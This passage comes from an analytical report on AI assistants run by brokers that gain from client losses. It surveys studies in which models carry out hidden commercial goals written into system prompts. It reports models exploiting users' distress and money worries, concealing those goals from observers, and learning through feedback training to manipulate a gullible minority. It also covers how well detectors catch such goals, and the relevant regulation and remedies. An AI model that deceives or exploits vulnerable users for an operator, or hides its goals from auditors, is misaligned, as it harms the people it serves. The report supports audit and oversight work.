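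Clients who distrust a broker's assistant could also pay for an independent one, but they may underestimate its value. In Schleef's *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (2026), people were willing to pay for the better of two recommendation algorithms, but each extra dollar of estimated benefit raised the price they would pay by only $0.15 on average.

### Small stakes and real accounts

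The sums in these experiments were tiny. At the average returns in the fund experiment, choosing the worse provider cost an investor about 6 pence if they contributed everything, and no more than about 9 pence at any level of contribution. Many people may not have thought the chatbot's arithmetic worth checking for that amount. The same choice would leave someone with a £50,000 fund about £1,100 worse off, so they would have much more reason to check.

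Having more money at stake wouldn't necessarily make people more careful. A CFD client who has lost a month's wages has a strong reason to question the broker's assistant, but may also be desperate for a way to win the money back. None of these experiments included anyone in that position, and ethics committees wouldn't let researchers cause such losses.

Participants in the experiments also took advice only once or a few times, so they didn't have months of results to learn from. A broker's clients might stop listening to an assistant after repeated losses, or come to trust it far too much after winning their first few trades. Participants also had to talk to the adviser, while a broker's clients can choose not to use the assistant, which would make the average effect across all clients smaller.

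In one respect, the experiments probably overstate how well people discount such advice. Researchers put the bank's interest or the sponsored label directly in front of participants just before they chose. A broker's client may have to find the same information in a long legal document, on a site that also encourages them to trade.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with real customers of a large savings bank, comparing AI investment advice alone with AI advice that passed through a human banker. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, and the banker didn't necessarily make it worse, according to HEC Paris. The researchers attribute the customers' greater willingness to follow the advice to the comfort of having a person involved. If that comfort doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, adding a friendly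 employee to a biased assistant could make clients discount its advice even less.

A broker could test the effect of stating plainly in the chat what it earns when clients lose, using a holdout group that doesn't see the statement. It couldn't ethically run an experiment in which it instructs its assistant to mislead a random half of its clients.

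## Whether tests can detect a hidden commercial goal

Researchers can instruct an AI assistant to mislead invented clients, so that no real person is hurt. These tests show which models go along with an operator's commercial goal and how much an outsider can learn about that goal from the conversation alone.

### How a commercial goal gets into an assistant

The simplest way to give an assistant a hidden commercial goal is to write it in the system prompt, where even a mild suggestion can be enough. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and suggested in the prompt that they prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

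An operator can also train a model on results, such as whether clients left their money in the account. More crudely, it can try several prompts and keep the one that brings in the most money. Either way, the assistant can end up serving a goal that nobody wrote down.

Training can make a model behave harmfully toward only a small group of users. In an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them were gullible people who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. After training, the model encouraged these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by background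 details about each user, without being told to look for gullible people.

The trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others it made the behaviour subtler. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings stopped lying and began talking people out of booking. All the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real ones. But a broker that scored chats by deposits minus withdrawals would create a similar incentive to manipulate clients, because many of the high scores could come from those who are easiest to persuade.

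Later evidence on sales is weaker than its headline figures suggest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on simulated customers' preferences between sales pitches. For one model, deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, which they report as a 14% rise. The largest increase was from 0.91% to 1.43%. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about five more misleading pitches, which could easily be chance. They also tested election messages and social media posts, and the evidence is stronger across all the tests together because harmful content increased in most of them.

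In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model in simulated bargaining and rewarded it only for the seller's profit. The model matched or beat much larger models at extracting money from buyers.

Companies already train assistants on sales results. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, describes Javo, an assistant trained to prefer replies that came before a purchase, booking or sales lead over replies after which the customer stalled or left. Tannenbaum's company, which sells Javo, tested it on 100 live websites with 14.8 million visitors. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no assistant, with no increase in returns or complaints. The study had no independent review, and it didn't measure whether customers were better off. Returns would be an especially poor measure of that at a broker, because clients can't return a losing trade.

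For an investigator, the most useful part of the study is its comparison of Javo with a general-purpose model. Both assistants had the same prompt for each site, except that the general-purpose model also got a page of sales advice. Yet visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or become a lead. An investigator who read only the two prompts would probably have wrongly picked the general-purpose model as the harder seller.

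### A test with one changed sentence

Written goals are easier to study because a researcher can remove the goal and see what changes. Jiang and colleagues did this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions, including the airline customer's choice between the voucher and the refund. Their method has four steps.

1. **Record the model's own recommendation.** The researchers asked each model the question 20 times without a goal. They kept a scenario only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of those agreed. In the airline example, all 20 favoured the refund.
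2. **Make the other option the goal.** They added a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to get the customer to take the voucher.
3. **Change one sentence about the customer.** Half the customers wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now", and the other half wrote "Money is not an issue for me right now". Similar pairs covered anxiety, lack of knowledge and having nobody to talk to.
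4. **Compare the replies.** Two AI judges checked whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. Sympathy alone didn't count.

For each scenario, each model wrote two replies for every combination of four situations, two versions of the sentence and five prompts, or 80 replies in total. After the first step, 7,745 of the 8,100 combinations of model and scenario remained, which gives 619,600 replies.

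The fourth step uses the same difference-in-differences method as the study of the American leverage cap:

targeting effect = (tight, goal − tight, no goal) − (comfortable, goal − comfortable, no goal)

Each term is the share of replies that exploit what the customer wrote. Suppose a goal raises this share from 3% to 25% for customers who are short of money, and from 1% to 12% for those who are not. The targeting effect is 22 − 11 = 11 percentage points. Subtracting the increase for customers who are not short of money matters because an assistant told to sell may use any personal detail, for example by telling a comfortable customer to treat themselves.

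### Which models resisted the operator

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal; the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. In the table, the "policy" prompt adds that management and the legal team have approved the goal. The "points" prompt offers 100 points for success and tells the assistant to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears.

| Model | No goal | Goal stated | Goal to be concealed | Policy | Points |
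|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0% | 31.3% | 10.0% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.2% | 66.9% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 7.9% | 88.0% | 49.4% | 89.0% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 16.1% | 91.4% | 58.2% | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Nine open-source models | 13.9% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 62.5% | 69.3% |

Open-source models pushed users about half as much when told to conceal the goal, so an operator that wants to avoid detection gives up some influence.

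Twelve models used a user's distress or money worries to support the goal. When the researchers stated the goal openly, the targeting effect across the open-source models was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, it was 19.4 and 21.6 points. Models used a lack of knowledge slightly less often than they used knowledge, and whether the user had anybody to talk to made no difference.

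In one reply, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite told a waiter who was short of money to stop a course of antibiotics after four days and "save your hard-earned money". GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to sell a $120 seat selection but advised a customer who was worried about money not to buy it.

No ordinary business gains when patients don't finish their antibiotics, so the push rates partly measure how readily models follow harmful instructions of any kind. The scenarios in which the operator wanted to sell something costlier or faster are closer to a broker's situation. In those scenarios, distress had a targeting effect of 14.5 points and money worries only 5.7. Money worries had their largest effect when the goal was to make someone skip a protection, such as a medical treatment or an inspection.

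Jiang and colleagues tested no Claude models, although by Chmiel's count nine of ten broker AI agents run on Claude. Wu and colleagues tested an older Claude model, Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time, compared with 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In another test, they told models to promote payday lenders to a user in serious financial trouble when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in 0% to 1% of replies, while every other model they tested did so in at least 60%.

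Claude did badly on another measure, however, which a single score for resisting operators would hide. When a customer asked for a particular flight and Claude mentioned a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 98% of the time.

A prompt's wording can also give false reassurance. Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, and most then recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. An investigator who found this instruction in a broker's prompt would still need to test what the assistant wrote.

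GPT-6.1-sol shows that a developer can build a model that hardly responds to an operator's hidden commercial goals. But such a model protects only the customers of firms that use it, and an operator that wants a more obedient assistant can choose another model.

### What an outsider can tell from the conversation

A consumer group reading complaints usually has the chat but not the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models as detectors, using labelled replies from the open-source models. They tested the detectors on new scenarios and on replies from GPT and Gemini models that weren't in the training data.

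One task was to distinguish sales pitches that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary ones. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best detector was right 79% of the time when it had only the reply and 83% when it also had the customer's message. General-purpose AI models that were given instructions but no special training were right at most 62% of the time.

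On replies from open-source models, the best detector missed 28.6% of the exploitative pushes aimed at people short of money, who most needed protection, but only 10.4% of those aimed at people who said money was no problem. A kind reply to someone in trouble also mentions the trouble, so it can look much like an exploitative one. Detectors also did worse on a type of vulnerability they hadn't been trained on. A client desperate to win back trading losses, for example, doesn't clearly match any of the four situations in the study.

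#### Tracing a push to the operator

Because models sometimes push an option without being instructed to, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell instructed pushes from spontaneous ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen instructed push higher than a randomly chosen spontaneous one. Random guessing would get 50%, and a perfect detector would get 100%.

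| Replies tested | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models, goal stated | Stated goals | 94.9% |
| Open-source models, goal concealed | Stated goals | 61.2% |
| GPT and Gemini models, goal concealed | Stated goals | 53.3% |
| GPT and Gemini models, goal concealed | Stated, concealed, policy and points prompts | 84.3% |

People also struggled to detect concealed goals. Two human annotators judged 50 pushes from the concealed-goal test; one was right 56% of the time and the other 66%. A detector trained on stated goals was right 58% of the time on the same 50.

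The recovery to 84.3% depended on training examples of concealment. When the researchers left concealed goals out of the mixed training data, AUROC on the open-source models' concealed pushes was only 59.5%. Training on stated goals plus two other styles of concealment (writing like a caring friend and giving only plain facts) raised it to 81.7%. An auditor therefore needs examples of similar tricks, but not the operator's exact wording.

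Testing a model over many conversations can reveal a hidden commercial goal that a single conversation can't. The open-source models pushed the goal in 26.2% of replies when they had to conceal it and in 13.9% when they had no goal. If an auditor initially thinks a concealed goal is as likely as none, seeing one push raises the probability of a concealed goal only to 65%. But in 200 conversations, the auditor would expect about 52 pushes with the goal and 28 without it, a gap of about five standard errors.

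This comparison requires the same model without the operator's instructions. If the operator trained the goal into the model, removing the prompt wouldn't remove the goal, and the auditor would need the developer's original version. Jiang and colleagues tested only goals written in the prompt, so it is unknown how well their detectors would work on trained goals.

The study also covered only single replies in English to invented customers with two options. A real client can object, ask about fees or come back the next day, and an assistant can build up pressure over weeks. The AI judges' labels agreed well with those of human annotators, but the two judges agreed with each other less often about exploitation than about pushing. The study measured what assistants wrote, while the human experiments tested their effect on people.

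### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that does well on a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in practice. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use Bayes' rule to show why:

share of alarms that are right = *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of replies that are exploitative, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *w* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The table applies this to 10,000 replies and a detector that catches 80% of exploitative replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

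| Exploitative replies | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 (9.1%) | 728 | 909 | 44% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

In one of the test sets that Jiang and colleagues used, which combined replies with no goal and replies with a stated one, 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes. This figure isn't an estimate for real websites. Their best detector caught 67% of the exploitative pushes in that set, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the other replies. If 1% of replies were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same, only about 16% of flagged replies would be exploitative.

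More capable AI judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Srivastav and colleagues tested judges on ten kinds of hidden influence, including undisclosed product promotion. Without being told which kind to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 20% of cases and wrongly flagged 19% of clean replies. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged only 10% but missed 27%. These were fairly obvious cases in single replies, so subtler ones would probably be harder to detect.

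Screening can still save an auditor a lot of reading. In the 1% example, an auditor who checked all 1,070 alarms would find 80 exploitative replies, while one who read 1,070 replies at random would find about 11. But because most of the alarms are false, an alarm alone is a poor basis for penalising an operator.

### Paired test accounts

An auditor with access to the assistant can test it without waiting for complaints, by opening pairs of accounts that differ in one respect and asking the same question from each. At a broker, for example, both clients might have lost $600 on gold and ask whether to keep trading. One adds that the money was for rent, and the other says they can easily afford the loss.

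Replies vary from one conversation to the next, so a single pair of conversations proves little. If the assistant encourages another trade in 20% of conversations with financially comfortable clients and 30% of conversations with clients who have lost their rent money, the auditor would need about 290 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 20% and 40%, about 80 of each would be enough. Whoever scores the replies should not know which kind of client received each one, at least when judging whether it encourages a trade.

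A gap between customer groups shows that an assistant treats them differently but doesn't identify the cause. In the flight test by Wu and colleagues, models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64.1% of the time and to disadvantaged customers 48.6% of the time, though the operator's instructions didn't ask them to distinguish between the two groups. The absence of a gap doesn't clear the operator either, since an assistant that pushes every customer equally hard would show none. In both cases, the auditor also needs replies from the same model without the operator's prompt.

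#### When real clients get different treatment

Test accounts may never trigger the behaviour that harms real clients. A broker's assistant could have instructions that depend on a client's deposits, losses and trading history. Spot Option's partners often wanted favourable odds for clients who might deposit more, and worse odds for those who were winning. A test account with $100 in it might never have been given the worse odds.

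Training can lead an assistant to treat some users differently without a rule telling it to, as Williams and colleagues found when 2% of users were gullible. Suppose an assistant misbehaves only with a type of client that makes up one in 50 clients. An auditor who tried 50 randomly chosen client profiles would have a 36% chance of missing that type. With 150 profiles, the chance would fall to about 5%. The auditor would also have to repeat the conversations for each profile to distinguish a pattern from a stray bad reply.

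An operator might also recognise the tests, because dozens of new accounts asking the same question in the same words don't look like ordinary clients. It would help to vary the wording and timing, and to recruit real clients to share their conversations, though volunteers may differ from the clients most at risk.

A regulator with access to internal records could avoid using test accounts. It could take real clients' messages and account data, change one sentence, and generate new replies with the operator's model and prompt. This would reproduce the information the assistant had about each client, and there would be no test account to recognise. The method would still miss harm outside the chat, such as a salesperson calling a client after reading the conversation. A holdout comparison could detect the resulting losses if the calls depended on clients having access to the assistant.

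## Rules and remedies for assistants whose operators gain from user losses

An audit can show that a broker's assistant pushes clients to trade, but whether the broker has broken a rule depends on where the client lives and, often, on whether the conversation counts as advice. Much of the existing law applies to an assistant as it would to a salesperson. The law is weakest where the assistant encourages trading in general and never recommends a particular trade.

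### Rules that already apply in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires brokers to act in their clients' best interests and to take all appropriate steps to prevent or manage conflicts of interest. If those steps aren't enough to protect clients, the broker must disclose the conflict before doing business with them. The detailed rules treat disclosure as a last resort, so a broker can't comply just by disclosing that it profits from client losses.

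Further duties depend on what the assistant tells the client. "Given your savings, you should buy gold today" is investment advice, and the broker must first check that the trade suits the client's finances, goals and ability to bear losses. Using an automated system doesn't reduce that responsibility. If the assistant gives only information rather than advice, such as "Gold has risen 2% since Monday", the broker just has to check that the client knows enough to understand the risks before trading a CFD. If they don't, the broker may warn them and let them go ahead. Vendors such as Leverate, which calls its assistant educational, therefore have an obvious reason to avoid giving advice.

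MiFID II also forbids firms to pay or assess staff in ways that conflict with clients' best interests. Commission on deposits minus withdrawals, which Spot Option recommended to its partners, would be hard to reconcile with that rule. An assistant trained to maximise the same figure isn't staff, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the general duties instead.

The EU AI Act adds two bans that apply in every industry.

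| | Ban on manipulation | Ban on exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| Effect on the person | Appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and leads to one they would not otherwise have made | Materially distorts their behaviour |
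| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely |

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. For a company with Plus500's 2025 income from customers, about $730 million, 7% would be about $51 million. The Act's preamble covers financial harm, even if the firm didn't intend it, but excludes common commercial practices, such as advertising, that are otherwise lawful.

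Suppose an assistant tells a client who has lost the rent money that one larger trade is the only way to get it back. The claim is deceptive, it exploits the client's money troubles, and the likely loss is serious, so both bans could apply. Probably neither applies if the assistant cheerfully lists the day's biggest price moves and the client trades more. By the earlier estimate, the extra trading that Bridgewise reported would cost each client little but would cost the whole group millions of dollars. The manipulation ban covers significant harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that small losses add up to such harm, but would still have to show manipulation or deception.

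### The FCA's review and its response

The AI Act doesn't bind Britain, and the FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI. It relies on existing rules, above all the Consumer Duty. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises the duty as requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support customers' financial objectives.

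The FCA's board commissioned *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. In it, Sheldon Mills warns that an assistant may look neutral while being "optimised for engagement, conversion or revenue". Such an assistant might nudge people towards a sale, discourage them from switching or play down a product's exclusions. Firms can already steer customers with defaults and prompts, but AI could let them learn which prompt works best on each person and adapt it in real time. Mills also notes that people who only approve or observe what an AI agent does may be less likely to notice poor treatment.

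The seven recommendations include a review of the boundary between regulated and unregulated services, AI tools for supervisors, and a public-interest AI service to help people with their finances. In *FCA eyes tougher AI rules as Brits turn to chatbots*, Koopman (2026) presented the review as a call by the FCA for greater powers. This slightly overstates the case, because the decisions are up to the FCA's board and executives.

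Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* on 19 October 2026. The FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The same day, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains, and they add no new requirements. One example concerns testing results across groups of customers, and this kind of test could show whether an assistant treats losing clients worse.

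In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of firms whose AI can act for customers. According to Albu, the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the system. A British broker that buys a biased assistant is therefore still responsible for it. The vendor may also need authorisation if its product gives financial advice or promotes investments.

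The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, which leaves an obvious gap, while tools built specifically for financial advice would probably fall inside it. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's position on chatbots "deserves serious scrutiny". The Mills Review recommended that the FCA examine the scale and effects of these chatbots within three to six months, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

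EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of UK adults aged 18 to 40 who were investing or thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. Rusu asked AI providers for clear disclaimers but set no deadline. Those disclaimers would describe the limits of the information, but not who profits from a client's next trade.

### The American rule that never took effect

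In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed at this conflict. A broker or investment adviser would have had to check whether any technology it used to predict or guide investors' behaviour put the firm's interests ahead of theirs. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and keep records of the process. The rule would have covered any interaction with an investor, including a chat that only provided information.

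Suppose a broker's app ranks ten shares for a client partly by how much the broker earns from each trade. Removing the earnings input eliminates the conflict. The broker could instead use earnings only to break ties between shares that are equally good for the client, which would arguably neutralise the conflict. An auditor could run the ranking with and without the input and check whether it moved any share above one that was better for the client.

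The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an association of more than 250 consumer groups, strongly supported the rule. It argued that disclosure wouldn't work because these conflicts change too quickly and are too complex for most investors to protect themselves. It also pointed out that firms can use prompts, games and chatbots to steer people "without making formal recommendations". A system might also learn to favour the firm without anyone designing it to.

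The SEC's two dissenting commissioners and much of the industry objected that the definition of technology was so broad that it could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The definition of a conflict was also broad, since firms would have had to check any tool that took their interests into account at all. Critics added that American securities law normally lets firms disclose a conflict and get the client's consent, and that small firms might drop useful tools to avoid the paperwork.

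The objection about spreadsheets was a good one, but a narrower definition could have answered it by covering only systems that use the firm's revenue, or the client's deposits, trading or retention, as an input or a training target. The objection about consent is harder to answer, because it is a disagreement about whether clients can judge these conflicts at all.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future action would start with a new proposal. American brokers must still act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. That duty does not cover the steering that the Consumer Federation described, which involves no recommendation, and the withdrawal left this gap open.

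### What developers let operators do

Most operators build on another company's model, so the developer's rules can affect an assistant long before a regulator looks at it.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does but not turn it against its users. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't manipulate them against their interests by creating false urgency, exploiting their emotions or threatening them. The table applies this distinction to invented instructions from a broker.

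| Instruction in the system prompt | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Discuss only our own products." | Allowed as a restriction |
| "Do not discuss fees." | Allowed, but a client who asks about fees should learn that the assistant can't help with that |
| "Tell anyone withdrawing money that a rare opportunity closes tonight." | Forbidden, as false urgency |
| "Explain that we never profit from client losses." | Allowed if true. If it is false, Claude has no way of knowing |

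The first instruction is harmless at a furniture shop, but at a broker it could hide safer alternatives from someone who has just lost the rent money. FXCM could have written the last instruction in 2011.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its equivalent document, in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm limits set by OpenAI, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. But a broker's chat involves two sets of intentions, the broker's in the system prompt and the client's in the message. A model that follows a hidden sales goal is being faithful to the broker's intentions, so the client's protection depends on OpenAI's limits and on how the model weighs the other values.

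Developers enforce these rules mainly through training, with uneven results, as the tests of commercial goals showed for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Contracts with AI developers are a second safeguard. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy treats investment advice to consumers as a high-risk use, so the operator must tell people that AI is involved and have a qualified professional review the advice before it reaches them. A live chat can hardly meet the review requirement, which gives brokers another reason to describe their assistants as educational.

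A developer can cut off an operator that breaks its policy. But the developer earns money from that operator's use of the model, so it has a conflict of interest too. Users can't enforce the policy, and an operator that loses access can switch to an open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

### Seven possible remedies

#### Disclosure

A regulator could require an assistant to state what its operator gains from the user's decision. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) suggests a notice at the top of the message whenever a reasonable person would think that ownership, money or politics had compromised the assistant. For example, an assistant asked about small-business loans would have to mention that its operator takes money from payday lenders.

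The experiments on bank chatbots and sponsored books give little reason to expect users to discount the advice enough. A more specific notice might work better. "We gained $600 from your trades this week" is much harder to ignore than "we may act as counterparty", and the broker already has the figure.

FXCM falsely promised its clients that it didn't trade against them. Disclosure rules won't stop a firm that is willing to lie, but they make the lie easier to punish, because an investigator only has to compare the firm's statement with its accounts and needn't prove that any particular advice was bad.

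#### Registration of commercial goals

Regulators could require an operator to file its assistant's commercial goals with them before using it. ESMA set a rough precedent by requiring an approved prospectus for exempted binary options. This remedy has fewer advocates than the others, but Lange's proposed independent review of developers' training and evaluation would need much the same information.

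Operators would object that prompts are trade secrets and change every week, but a confidential filing with automatic updates would deal with most of that. A bigger problem is that an assistant can acquire a goal nobody wrote down. The register would therefore have to include the rewards used in training and the figures the operator uses to choose between versions. If a broker registers its assistant's purpose as "customer education" but keeps whichever version brings in the most deposits, the mismatch is evidence against the broker.

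FXCM disguised its share of trading profits as a fee on volume, and would presumably have registered it as a fee. A register is therefore of little use unless someone compares it with other records.

#### Records and access for auditors

Mills argues that people can challenge an AI-driven decision only if they can tell that something went wrong, the firm has kept records, someone can explain the decision, and there is a clear route for complaints. For a broker's assistant, the records should include the conversation, the system prompt, the model version and what the client did next. EU brokers already have to keep communications about trades for at least five years, but that rule may not cover a chat in which the assistant talks a client out of a withdrawal.

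Cost is a weak objection to keeping records of conversations with assistants. If each of Australia's 195,386 retail CFD clients exchanged 1,000 one-kilobyte messages a year with an assistant, the records for that year would take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

Privacy is a better objection to keeping full records, because a full record of clients' fears and money troubles is what Leverate already sells to brokers. Lange similarly concedes that developers can detect slow harm only by watching users more closely. A separate custodian could hold the record and give access to clients, auditors and regulators but not to sales staff. This would also have preserved the trading histories of SpotFN's clients.

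Auditors would also need the model itself. If a developer retires the version that a broker used, nobody can generate new replies with and without the broker's instructions. The developer would have to keep old versions available to investigators, or regulators would have to test each version while it is in use.

#### A legal duty of loyalty

Trustees, lawyers and some financial advisers are fiduciaries, so they must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. Lange argues that a company takes on this role when it designs an assistant to appear to act for the user and invites the user to rely on it over time. The duty falls on whoever controls the relevant feature. If a broker writes its own prompts and rewards, the duty would fall largely on the broker.

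Harm isn't necessary for a breach. A trustee who puts trust money into a business they own has broken the duty even if the investment does well. Lange sets out three steps for dealing with a conflict:

1. Eliminate it if possible.
2. If not, neutralise it so that it can't affect the decision.
3. If neither is possible, stop the activity.

An unhedged broker could eliminate its gain from user losses by hedging. A fee-only broker would have to change how it charges to eliminate its interest in trading, but it could try to neutralise that interest by keeping revenue targets away from the team that designs the assistant. Lange also asks for independent review, audit trails and named people who answer for decisions. A human adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but when an operator trains its assistant on retention, the commercial target becomes part of what produces the advice. The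 two are hard to separate with current methods, so the operator would have to stop training on retention.

Erickson is more lenient and would let the operator disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to answer. Erickson argues that the duty can bind the company behind a chatbot, even if critics are right that the chatbot is only a tool. Erickson also rejects the concern that the assistant would have to nag users, because a fiduciary may still discuss gambling while warning of the risks or suggesting a helpline to someone who shows clear signs of a problem.

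Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more serious objection in 2019 to earlier proposals to treat internet platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that a company that makes its money from users' attention has a conflict of interest built into its business, and that a grand-sounding duty might take the place of tougher measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to long-term assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. That helps, but the unhedged broker is the sort of business Khan and Pozen described. For such a firm, the duty either forces it to change how it makes money or has very little effect.

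Brokers have also had duties for years and have not always obeyed them. A firm that expects to get caught one time in four breaks even on misconduct if the penalty is four times the gain. For the $77 million that FXCM received from its secret partner, that penalty would be about $308 million, but the actual one was $7 million. FXCM also lost its licence, which may have mattered more to it than the fine.

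#### Separating the adviser from the firm that profits

A broker can't write the instructions for an adviser that belongs to someone else. Mills suggests that an agent the consumer sets up could filter out manipulative prompts and compare options across the whole market. The public-interest service that the review recommends would be another independent source of help.

But someone has to pay for independent advice, and Schleef's experiment suggests that users would pay much less than it is worth to them. Public money or a levy on brokers could cover the cost, although a levy based on trading volume would give the service a stake in trading too. Platforms and app stores also have commercial arrangements, which Mills warns may shape choices through rankings and defaults.

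Brokers have also faked independence, SpotFN's owner with a trading-tips site and FXCM with HFT Co. The Consumer Federation of America saw the same weakness in the SEC's proposal and asked the SEC to make clear that the proposal covered affiliated companies' conflicts. A rule on separation has to cover financial ties as well as ownership. It also has to cover instructions sent to a client's own assistant through a connection, such as Leverate's request that the assistant discuss only the broker's products.

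#### Removing the gain

Regulators could change how the operator earns money rather than regulate the assistant. They could cap brokers' fees, ban commission or require brokers to hedge. ESMA's exemption for hedged binary options worked this way.

Compulsory hedging might cost brokers less than one would expect, since even iFOREX, which doesn't hedge externally, earns mostly from charges. But brokers would also have to pay for the hedging itself, which would be harder for small ones.

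Hedging alone isn't enough, because a fully hedged broker that charges a fee on each trade can still do a lot of damage with an assistant that constantly suggests trades. Replacing those fees with a flat monthly charge would address that, but people who rarely trade would then subsidise those who trade every day.

#### Bans

A ban can target the operator, by forbidding any firm that gains from users' losses from running an assistant that gives advice. It can also target conduct, by forbidding such a firm's assistant from proposing a trade after a loss or arguing against a withdrawal. Lange's third step, stopping the activity, leads to a ban on the operator when nothing else works.

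Banning a type of firm from offering assistants would also remove useful ones, such as those that explain a margin call at 3 a.m. The ban would also have to define "assistant". When regulators banned binary options, firms moved to similar products, and an operator could likewise replace its chatbot with "smart search" or a human reading an AI-written script. Banning the conduct itself avoids this if the rule applies to both salespeople and software.

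### Where each remedy would have worked

The table compares the remedies in three cases: FXCM's secret share of trading profits, a broker's assistant that makes clients trade 20% more, and a companion that hints at a secret when the user says goodbye.

| Remedy | FXCM | Assistant that increases trading | Companion that delays goodbyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Useless while the firm lies, but the lie is easier to prove | Probably a small effect | Probably a small effect |
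| Registration | Helps if someone checks it against the invoices | Works if it covers training rewards | Works if it covers training rewards |
| Records and audits | Expose it if auditors see contracts too | Show the size of the effect, given a holdout group | Show the size of the effect, given a neutral reply to compare |
| Duty of loyalty | Clear breach | Breach if the broker optimised for volume | Breach if the company optimised for time |
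| Separation | Separate ownership would hide the problem | Works if the client's assistant is truly independent | Hardly possible, since the conversation is the product |
| Removing the gain | Works if it covers partners' profits | Works only if fees on trades go too | Partial, since a subscription still rewards staying |
| Ban on the conduct | Adds little, because FXCM was already deceiving clients | Works if it covers prompts to trade | Works if it covers pressure to stay |

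Audit access helps in every column, and several of the other remedies depend on it, but it doesn't change anyone's incentives. Hedging does change them, but only for the part of the conflict that comes from losses.

### The hedging exemption as a test for an AI adviser

ESMA's 2018 exemption combined several remedies in three conditions, and each can be rewritten for an assistant.

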